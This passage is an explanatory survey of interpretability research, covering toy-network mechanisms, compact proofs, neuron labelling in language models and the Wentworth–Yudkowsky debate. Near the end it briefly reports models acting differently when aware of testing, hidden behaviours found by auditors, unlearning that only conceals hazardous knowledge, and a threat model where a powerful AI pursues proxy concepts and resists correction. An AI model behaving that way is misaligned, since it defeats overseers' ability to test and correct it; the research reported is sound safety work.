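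Chughtai and colleagues gave extensive evidence for their mechanism. The main network represented each permutation both as a 4 × 4 matrix and as +1 or −1, depending on whether the permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. These two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores and nearly all of its input weights. The researchers could also reconstruct the product matrices from the neurons almost exactly. When they removed the 4 × 4 product from the neurons' outputs, the error rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the roughly 4.8 expected from guessing. But they did not fully explain how neurons that only add numbers and set negative results to zero could multiply matrices.

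Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the simple +1 and −1. They found neurons that in effect follow individual cards. For example, a neuron can help detect whether the card in place 1 ends up in place 5. The first permutation sends this card to some intermediate place, and the second permutation fills place 5 from some intermediate place. The neuron has a number for each possibility:

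| Intermediate place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First permutation sends the card here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Second permutation fills place 5 from here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The neuron adds one number from each row. The sum is zero exactly when the two intermediate places are the same, meaning the card goes from place 1 to place 5. Since the neuron outputs zero when the sum is negative, a second neuron with reversed signs responds to those cases. The 24 permutations that send a card from place 1 to place 5 form a set called a *coset*. When either neuron is active, it lowers the scores of all 24. With neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing place, the right answer is the only one whose score isn't lowered.

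Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five cards. When they removed every neuron that did not fit the coset pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 networks and fell to 98% or 99% in the other two. They then changed the networks in ways that should have specific effects if the coset account is right.

| Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% |
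| Reverse the signs for one input | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | 100% |
| Give each neuron the absolute value of its sum | 100% |

The last change best distinguishes the two accounts. With absolute values, a single neuron can detect any sum other than zero, so the coset account predicts that the network will work even better. The matrix account gives no reason to expect an improvement. The network's error fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth.

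They also argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits their own account equally well. For the 4 × 4 matrices, the diagonal sum in step 3 is one less than the number of cards that the candidate and the right answer send to the same place. A network that follows cards would therefore produce scores that look as if it had multiplied matrices.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams described individual neurons correctly, but neither explained how the neurons work together. The coset account specifies when a neuron's sum should be zero but not how large it should be otherwise, and it leaves out the constants that the network adds to its scores.

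Their own account uses the geometric fact that the matrices can move a small set of points onto one another. For four cards, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and each permutation of the cards moves the corners in a different way. For five cards, they can be five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The network devotes one or more neurons to each of the 25 ordered pairs of these points. After it adds up the neurons' contributions, a candidate's score depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer, whatever the two inputs were.

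The earlier findings follow from this. Permutations that leave a point in the same place have the same effect on a neuron, which produces the coset pattern, and all the points in a set belong to one representation. For five cards, there are two representations with 4 × 4 matrices, and Chughtai's team had left open why the networks learned one much more often. The account explains this, because the more common one needs only five points and 25 neurons, while the other needs ten points and 100 neurons.

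Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset account cannot fit and got results in the same direction. Stander's results were therefore weak evidence for the coset account, although different results could have refuted it. This should worry researchers who study larger models, where interventions are often the best evidence available.

### Clock and pizza

Networks can also learn more than one mechanism for modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called Nanda's rotation method the "clock". It requires multiplication, which a transformer can do with *attention*, the part that sets how much each position in the input draws on the others. The team trained a transformer with its attention fixed to weight both numbers equally. It still placed the numbers on circles and got every sum right, but it used a different method,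 which they called the "pizza".

The pizza method takes the midpoint between two numbers on a dial. On a dial with 12 places, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 0 and 4. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8, which is opposite 2. On this dial, all three pairs add up to 4, and their midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint.

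The numbers 5 and 11 also add up to 4, but they sit opposite each other. Their midpoint is the centre of the dial, where all the lines cross, so the method fails. On a dial with p places and frequency k, the pizza's score for a candidate c is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor shrinks to zero as the inputs a and b approach opposite sides of the dial. A network can partly make up for this by using several dials, since numbers that are opposite on one dial may not be opposite on another.

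To tell the methods apart, Zhong and colleagues kept one of the circles in which the network arranged the numbers and removed the rest. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula then accounted for 99% of the variation in the output scores and the clock formula for 75%. As they increased the strength of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles.

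A researcher who found circles and waves in a pizza network could easily mistake it for a clock network, and the final scores would reinforce the mistake. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examined a network that mainly uses the pizza method and found that the clock formula fitted its final scores better, accounting for 98% of the variation compared with 86% for the pizza formula. The neurons also contained weaker waves at twice the main frequency. Doubling the frequency makes opposite numbers coincide, so these waves support the right answer where the pizza method is weakest, which makes the output look like that of a clock network.

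Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza are more alike than they seem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats both as versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. A prime such as 113 cannot be split into smaller factors like this, but each neuron is active for a group of answers that are neighbours on its dial, and a few dials together identify one answer.

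In most of the settings they tried, McCracken's team could replace the neurons with simple waves without reducing the network's accuracy. The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their networks followed this closely. They believe the same idea covers permutation networks, for which they accept Stander's coset account, but they tested only addition. They also could not explain why the number of frequencies in networks with one hidden layer is about half the modulus when the inputs are fixed symbols, but only a handful when the network can learn how to represent the inputs.

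*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly hypothesises that clock and pizza networks compute the same map from a torus to a circle, with different steps in between. Two dial positions together define a point on the torus, the surface of a doughnut, and their sum is a point on the circle.

The common description may well be correct, but it covers both methods because it leaves out how the network combines the two inputs. McCracken and colleagues compare the methods to different implementations of one search algorithm. Someone who wants to know where a network will fail still needs the details, because a damaged pizza network, unlike a damaged clock network, gets opposite numbers wrong.

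### Proofs as a test of understanding

Anyone can prove how accurate a network is at addition modulo 113 by running it on all 12,769 pairs. This requires no understanding of how the network works, but it is impossible when a network has too many possible inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reasoned that someone who understands the mechanism should be able to prove the network's accuracy with less calculation. To write a *compact proof*, researchers use their explanation to simplify the network, and assume that whatever they have not explained reduces accuracy as much as it could. A good explanation leads to a short proof with a guarantee close to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, recommends the method because it measures an explanation's accuracy and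 simplicity together.

Gross and colleagues tried to verify a claimed mechanism in 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. The networks attend much more to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention.

| Basis of the proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
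|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The paths, plus how attention depends on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |

Using more of the explanation made the proofs much shorter but weakened the guarantees, because the explanation did not match the networks exactly. With proofs of the same length, networks that matched the explanation more closely tended to get stronger guarantees. This suggests that the strength of the guarantee measures how faithful an explanation is.

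Wu's team applied the test to the permutation dispute. They built an idealised version of each network from their account. The ideal network's symmetry let them check it on all 14,400 pairs with a single run. They then calculated how far the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones. The real network had to be right wherever the right answer's lead in the ideal network was larger than this gap.

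Of 100 new networks, 45% received a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy, and the average proof took about a third of the time needed to check every pair. For roughly half the networks, the proof guaranteed nothing. When Wu's team inspected these, many did depart from the account, for example because some pairs of points had no neuron. The coset account produced no useful guarantee for any network. That doesn't refute it, since turning an informal account into a proof involves choices, and different choices might have given a stronger guarantee. A strong guarantee is still good evidence for an explanation.

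Yip and colleagues tried to do the same for pizza networks that add modulo 59. They found that the neurons together estimate the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. This let them prove an upper limit on the whole layer's error without running it on every pair. The proven limits were 48% to 70% of the size of the correct output, more than ten times the true errors of 3% to 5%, even though this was only one layer of a network that several teams had studied closely.

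The gap grows with model size because small unexplained errors build up. In practice many cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can explain why they cancel. If each layer could at worst double the error it receives, twenty layers could multiply it by about a million. Gross's team found this problem even in a single layer. When they approximated each of four weight matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel, and suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of the typical case.

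This makes compact proofs a poor way to decide between the third and fourth views. Researchers could fail to find a compact proof either because the network has no short description or because they do not understand it yet.

### More than one explanation can fit

Maxime Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that the problem extends beyond the permutation dispute, which on its own might just reflect incomplete work by the first two teams. They trained tiny networks on logic functions such as "one or the other but not both" and listed every possible explanation of a given kind. Several different circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from algorithms instead of circuits, several algorithms passed the causal-abstraction test for one network, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

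Denis Sutter and colleagues went further the same year. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm fits every network if researchers may use any mapping at all between the two. They demonstrated this with language models that had random weights and could not do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. A sensible algorithm for the task still passed every swap test, because a flexible enough mapping supplied the computation that the researchers would have credited to the network.

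The usual safeguard is to allow only simple mappings, such as weighted sums. But this works only if the network stores information in a simple form, and a strange mechanism might not. Nguyen needed an unusual order of the numbers to make sense of modular multiplication, but took that order from known mathematics instead of adjusting it to the network. A mapping that researchers fit to the network needs much stronger checks, including a comparison with untrained networks.

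Compact proofs give some protection against overly flexible mappings, because nobody can prove that a network with random weights is accurate at a task it cannot do. But two explanations of an accurate network could still lead to equally good proofs.

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether a unique explanation is necessary. If researchers only want to predict and control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. That is reasonable under the conditions researchers have tested, but on new inputs the explanations could make different predictions, as the straight line and the cubic do.

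### What would make an explanation faithful?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, maintain that there is a right explanation to find. They call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate results also match the network's internal numbers, layer by layer. Suppose a network decides whether the sum of two numbers is even by checking whether both are even or both are odd. An explanation that begins by adding the numbers would be only behaviourally faithful, because no layer contains the total.

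Ayonrinde and Jaburi see a network's internal steps as an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which researchers try to extract. They also argue that each network has only one such explanation. It need not be interesting, since the network may have memorised its answers or may rely on unreliable rules. On their view, if several accounts pass the current tests, this shows only that the tests are too weak.

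Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition rules out explanations that match only the outputs. It also requires an explanation to be detailed enough to run as a program, which the coset account was not because it did not fix the neurons' values. They borrow David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical implementation, and they place faithfulness at the level of the algorithm. On this view, McCracken's template could be a true but less detailed description of both the clock and the pizza, even if their algorithms differ.

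Even with this definition, someone has to map an explanation's intermediate results to a network's internal numbers before comparing them. In the permutation networks, Chughtai's team could reconstruct the product matrices from the neurons, while Stander's team saw no matrix multiplication. Both observations can be correct. Each entry of the 4 × 4 matrix is a weighted sum of facts about which card goes where, so neurons that track card positions contain everything needed to reconstruct the matrix. Allowing only weighted sums as mappings would therefore not have settled the dispute, which required an account of how the neurons produce those values.

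### When nobody has proposed the right mechanism

All these methods work best when researchers already have a candidate explanation, and the candidates come from human concepts. Here, as with grokking, they came from standard mathematics. Cosets are built from subgroups, which are smaller families of permutations. The permutations of five objects have only 156 subgroups, and mathematicians had already listed them, so Stander's team could search for the right cosets by computer. The team still called the project "quite challenging" and was surprised by what it found.

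If the candidates don't include the right mechanism, researchers can only compare wrong ones. A wrong candidate may still do well, especially if it is partly right, and people may be more likely to accept it because it makes sense to them. A mechanism built from familiar concepts is less likely to be left out, because somebody will probably think of it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and acknowledge that it is unproven. The field's dependence on the assumption is not evidence that it is true. Even if people could understand every such algorithm once they saw it, they might not think of it themselves.

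A failed test can at least show that an explanation is missing something. Zhong's team found the pizza method after noticing that some networks responded to changes in their inputs in a way the clock method could not explain. Wu's team learned that their account did not cover every network when they tried to prove guarantees and failed. Such clues are easy to dismiss when the unexplained part is small. Zhong's team saw extra dials with doubled frequencies in their pizza network but judged them unimportant, because the three main dials alone got 99.7% of the sums right. A year later, Yip's team showed that waves of this kind help the network with the pairs its main method handles worst, so an explanation that left them out would be incomplete despite its nearly perfect score.

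## How much of a large language model can be read?

Researchers needed several attempts to explain tiny networks that only combined permutations. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model by current standards, has 458,752 neurons and does many kinds of tasks. Nobody could decode the whole model by hand, so researchers have mostly asked whether it has parts that people or other AI models can interpret one at a time. For several years, most of them thought that neurons could not be interpreted this way.

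### Why neurons looked tangled

Doubts about how much of a large language model can be read grew from polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cats and cars, so knowing that it is active reveals little about what the network has detected. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), published on Anthropic's interpretability research website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, reported that neurons with one clear meaning seemed to be especially rare in large language models.

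Superposition is one possible reason individual neurons are hard to interpret. As Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains, it lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons. Two concepts may share a neuron only because they rarely occur together, and another training run might pair them differently. The mix of concepts in a neuron would then be close to arbitrary, so researchers would have to separate them before they could study the network.

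### Sparse autoencoders and their shortfalls

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to do this separation. It works on the list of numbers x that a layer produces:

1. It computes a much longer list f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, from weighted sums of x, with negative results set to zero.
2. It rebuilds x as x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, where each d is a fixed direction. (There is usually also a constant.)
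3. Training adjusts the weights and directions to minimise |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. If superposition is right, each direction d should come to represent one of the overlapping concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

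However, the rebuilt list never exactly matches the original, and the missing part matters. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of putting the rebuilt numbers back into a language model. With the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. That loss came from using one autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a circuit takes several. Bushnaq thought many people had missed the problem because papers reported the change in error on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further reduction in error takes far more training. Leo Gao of OpenAI and Neel Nanda largely agreed, though Nanda said the conversion to computing power is hard to do well and guessed that autoencoders could still be useful.

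Readable features are also weaker evidence than they seem. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures.

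In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on sparse autoencoder features when the requests differed from the training examples. The team then gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. The features may still have been real, but separating them did not help with this task.

### Were the early examples misread?

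Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, worked with Olah on the original study of InceptionV1. In October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the evidence for superposition.

One early example was a car feature that, in the next layer, seemed to be spread over several dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the feature there so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he never saw a second example. He also now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's article about the essay. Olah's team had looked for a shared feature and found none, so the V shape may be another pattern that people miss until someone points it out.

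His strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer originally had almost no interpretable neurons. He added newer design features that help deep layers learn, kept the network's size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had neurons for many kinds of car. This counts against the idea that lack of room forces unrelated concepts together, because that would have made the smallest versions the most tangled.

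This is good evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for that network. But neurons near the end of an image classifier have an obvious set of things to represent, the classes, while a language model has no such list.

Neurons are not always the best parts to study in image networks either. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's most important neurons with its most important *principal components*, the directions along which a layer's activity varies most. The components accounted for more of what the network did, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. Cammarata could again attribute the result to the network's design, since AlexNet's is older than InceptionV1's, but then his conclusion would hold only for networks with certain designs.

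### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata proposes that the neurons that still seem to do several jobs develop through *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and extends during training to related ones, and from those to others. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined two unrelated things.

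A chain of associations can connect almost any two topics, so it would be easy to invent such a history for a neuron afterwards. Goodfire's later work mentions a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes. There are at least two easy explanations, since "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado" and Colorado has tornadoes. Following a neuron through training, as Cammarata did, gives better evidence because it shows which meaning came first and what each later one developed from.

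He gives a rough estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign, or *pole*, separately. About 90% of the poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

The figures were far lower in 2023. In the small model that Bricken's team studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. Some of it may also come from a broader idea of what counts as one job, and he acknowledges that the number depends on this choice and on how many weak activations a researcher includes. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also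 responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations occurred just before the word "boat", but the tool missed the connection because it looked only at earlier text.

### Can people or AI systems label a neuron?

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested these ideas more formally on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Such a model has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

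They first measured how many neurons the model needs at a time. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts and set the others to zero, the model's error in predicting text rose by 2.9%. They then sorted each neuron's uses into "modes", according to which earlier parts of the model triggered it and which later parts used its output. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron does, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

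- A model that had read the description judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to predict the neuron's strength at each token. In the range where the neuron was strongly active, putting in these values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
- A model used the description to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

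The 95% figure is the least impressive, because random text is an easy comparison. The label "Colorado" would pass that test even if the neuron responded to all the western states. Using a description to write text that triggers the neuron unusually strongly is harder, because the description has to work beyond the examples it came from. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

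What a neuron contributes may also be simpler than what triggers it. In many modern language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u. Its activation is

a = u × g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ),

and it adds a × w to the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. The sum g acts as a gate. If g = 4 and u = −2, the activation is about −7.9, while g = −4 with the same u gives only about 0.14. The direction w is fixed, so however varied its triggers are, the neuron can only add more or less of the same thing.

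Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, used this property to revisit the old objections in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely. John did not appear in an automatic description based on what triggers the neuron. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

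The researchers also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Facts were spread across neurons, as earlier researchers had thought, so making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

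These results do not rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the stream holds only 4,096 numbers, and all 458,752 neurons write to it. At most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another, so the neurons' directions have to overlap or repeat. Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. She also points out that a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into separately used pieces found fewer pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

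If she is right, the older view was partly correct. Researchers could label neurons directly but would still need a way to separate the overlapping signals that pass between them.

### Do the labels explain the computation?

A complete list of labels would be useful, but like a list of a company's job titles, it would not show how decisions are made. In *Media Monitor*'s summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and thought it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

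All of this predates the companion paper, which answers part of the complaint about a hunch. Potts's other point still holds. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, because a person can know what most neurons respond to and understand almost nothing of how they work together. When language models do addition, for example, neurons that seemed to follow separate rules about last digits may have been parts of one rotation.

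The number of neurons involved is another obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It measured how many neurons each model must keep per token for its error to rise by at most 2.9%. Among ordinary models, which have no experts, larger ones had to keep a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number.

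| Model family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number of neurons in that share grew about 20-fold. The test is somewhat stricter for larger models because its allowance is 2.9% of the model's original error, which is smaller in larger models. That may account for some of the increase, but probably not all of it.

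inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out the "shared expert", a group of neurons that processes every token, which Goodfire had left untouched. Counting it raises the share to about 18%, or 12% if researchers rank all the active neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet checked whether this was true of the model Goodfire used.

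These counts support a version of the fourth view that does not depend on superposition. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect one-line label in familiar terms, an account of how the model processes a single token could run to 286,000 lines, and the whole computation would still have no short description.

That figure covers everything the model does to predict a token, but a particular behaviour can involve far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons break up a model's computation into as few active parts as sparse autoencoders do. This let them trace circuits directly between neurons, using the model's gradients to estimate how much each neuron affects an answer. The same few dozen neurons contribute to adding numbers and to adding months. Researchers can therefore often get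 a short account of one behaviour if they know which behaviour to examine.

### Do the labels cover what matters?

A small rise in average error can hide a large change in rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one token in a million, and removing the weak activations changes what it does there. Even if this added 10 to the error on that token, the average would rise by only 0.00001. An account that leaves out the weak activations could therefore miss the behaviour people most want to predict.

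testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a related point by comparing Goodfire's results with the field's original purpose. Researchers wanted to explain models partly so that they could anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tested. Labels come from the text on which someone has watched the neurons, and a label that is 95% accurate there may fail on unusual text.

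Incomplete labels can still be useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Strengthening or weakening chosen neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The paper also compared models before and after extra training, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and applied the comparison to subliminal learning. In models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information, most of the methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

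The auditing result matters most here because the auditor did not know the hidden behaviour in advance. But the researchers could compare the model with the original, which narrowed the search to whatever had changed. When a strange concept forms during a model's main training, there is no earlier, harmless copy to compare it with.

### Google DeepMind changes its aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team would choose problems that matter directly for making advanced AI safe and suit its skills. The paper's main example came from Anthropic, where Jack Lindsey's team had altered the internal numbers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less aware that it was being tested. Testers could then better judge how it would behave in ordinary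 use. Lindsey's team needed a way to influence this one property but did not need to explain the rest of the model.

The team made this decision ten months before Cammarata's essay, and its aim was to choose the research that would help most with safety. The decision therefore doesn't necessarily support the fourth view, because a full account could be possible and still take too long to be useful for models that companies are about to release.

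### Turning activations into words

The simplest way to translate internal activity into text is the *logit lens*. In its last step, a language model compares its final list of internal numbers with a direction for each token in its vocabulary, which gives every token a score. The logit lens makes the same comparison with the numbers from an earlier layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. These tokens can be misleading, because later layers may change what the numbers mean.

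The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, takes the later layers into account. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes, per unit of input, when each input changes slightly. Here the inputs are the numbers at a middle layer and the outputs are those at the end.

For example, imagine a model with only two internal numbers, which end up as the scores for "Rome" and "Paris". A neuron in a middle layer adds 1 to the first number and nothing to the second, so the logit lens reads its output as "Rome". But suppose the later layers turn each unit of the first number into 0.2 units of the first and 0.9 of the second. The neuron then adds 0.2 to the final score for "Rome" and 0.9 to the final score for "Paris", so the J-lens reads its output as "Paris".

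The rates are exact only for tiny changes, and they vary with the text, so a single table of them is an approximation. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read the fixed direction that each neuron adds, and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs.

Another approach is to train a second language model to describe the first one's internal numbers in ordinary sentences, which can express more than a list of tokens. But the description may be a guess. If the numbers come from a passage about a trial, "the model is thinking about guilt" will sound right even if the numbers contain nothing about guilt. Researchers can check by swapping in numbers from a different passage to see whether the description changes, or by testing whether a model given only the passage produces the same description.

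All these methods produce human words, whatever the network contains. Some token always has the highest score, even if none fits. A concept people have no word for might come out as the nearest familiar word, which would make it look more human than it is. It might also come out as a list of words with no apparent connection, which researchers would probably dismiss as noise. Hewitt's team at first dismissed "lack", the word Gemma gave for one-sentence answers, but it turned out to work. Readable translations are therefore weak evidence for the second view, that networks come to share human concepts.

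A better test is to turn the words back into numbers and see what is lost. Goodfire's descriptions left 27% of the repairable damage unrepaired. The remainder could come from vague descriptions, mistakes by the model that used them, or something that has no human word, and the test cannot separate these causes. Researchers could look for cases where the unexplained part consistently changes a model's answers, then try to teach people the pattern through examples, as Schut's team did with the grandmasters. Someone who monitored a model only through such descriptions would miss any pattern they left out.

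## Does an unfamiliar mechanism fail in unfamiliar ways?

A pattern that nobody can put into words matters mainly because a network's internal concepts may agree with human ones on every training example and differ elsewhere, as the cubic and the straight line do at x = 4. The harm depends on which new cases come up and how badly the network gets them wrong. If the network keeps giving good answers, it might not matter how it reaches them.

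### Where Wentworth and Yudkowsky differ

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. Wentworth is less pessimistic, and in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* he traced most of the difference to one belief, the natural abstraction hypothesis. He thinks it is probably true, and his best guess was that Yudkowsky rejects it, at least for the concepts that matter most. Yudkowsky had written that an AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

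Wentworth then worked out what he would expect if the hypothesis were false. Suppose a company trains a very powerful AI system to protect people. If the human concept of a person has no short translation into the system's internal terms, the system will probably learn a substitute that picks out people in the training examples. A system able to reshape the world could then fill it with things that fit the substitute but are not people. Training it to follow instructions or accept correction would run into the same problem, because those concepts need translating too. Interpretability would not help much either, since any match between the system's concepts and human ones might fail in new situations. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of catastrophe would be reasonable in such a world. He gives about a 10% to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is right on this point.

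Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he expects some overlap. An AI system might well have a concept of an electron, because that concept helps to predict the natural world. He expects larger differences in concepts about what to do, and the largest in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own makeup. "Easy to understand" is one example, since it depends on who is trying to understand. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective, along with *corrigibility*, which roughly means willingness to accept correction. He also guessed that he and Wentworth disagreed more about whether machine learning can reliably give a system any intended goal, even if the system has the right concept. Wentworth doubted that this was the larger disagreement, because he does not expect ordinary training to do so either.

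The reply makes Yudkowsky's position harder to test with existing evidence. Studies of whether networks group cats with tigers or detect curves concern the kind of concept he expects people and AI systems to share, so they are very weak evidence about concepts such as "harm" or "consent".

Another commenter argued that a system good at predicting people should represent human values fairly explicitly, because what people value affects what they do. This is especially plausible for language models, which learn by predicting human writing. But the commenter saw little reason to expect the system to adopt those values. For example, a model could represent "harm" just as people do and still not avoid causing it.

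### Is acceptable behaviour enough?

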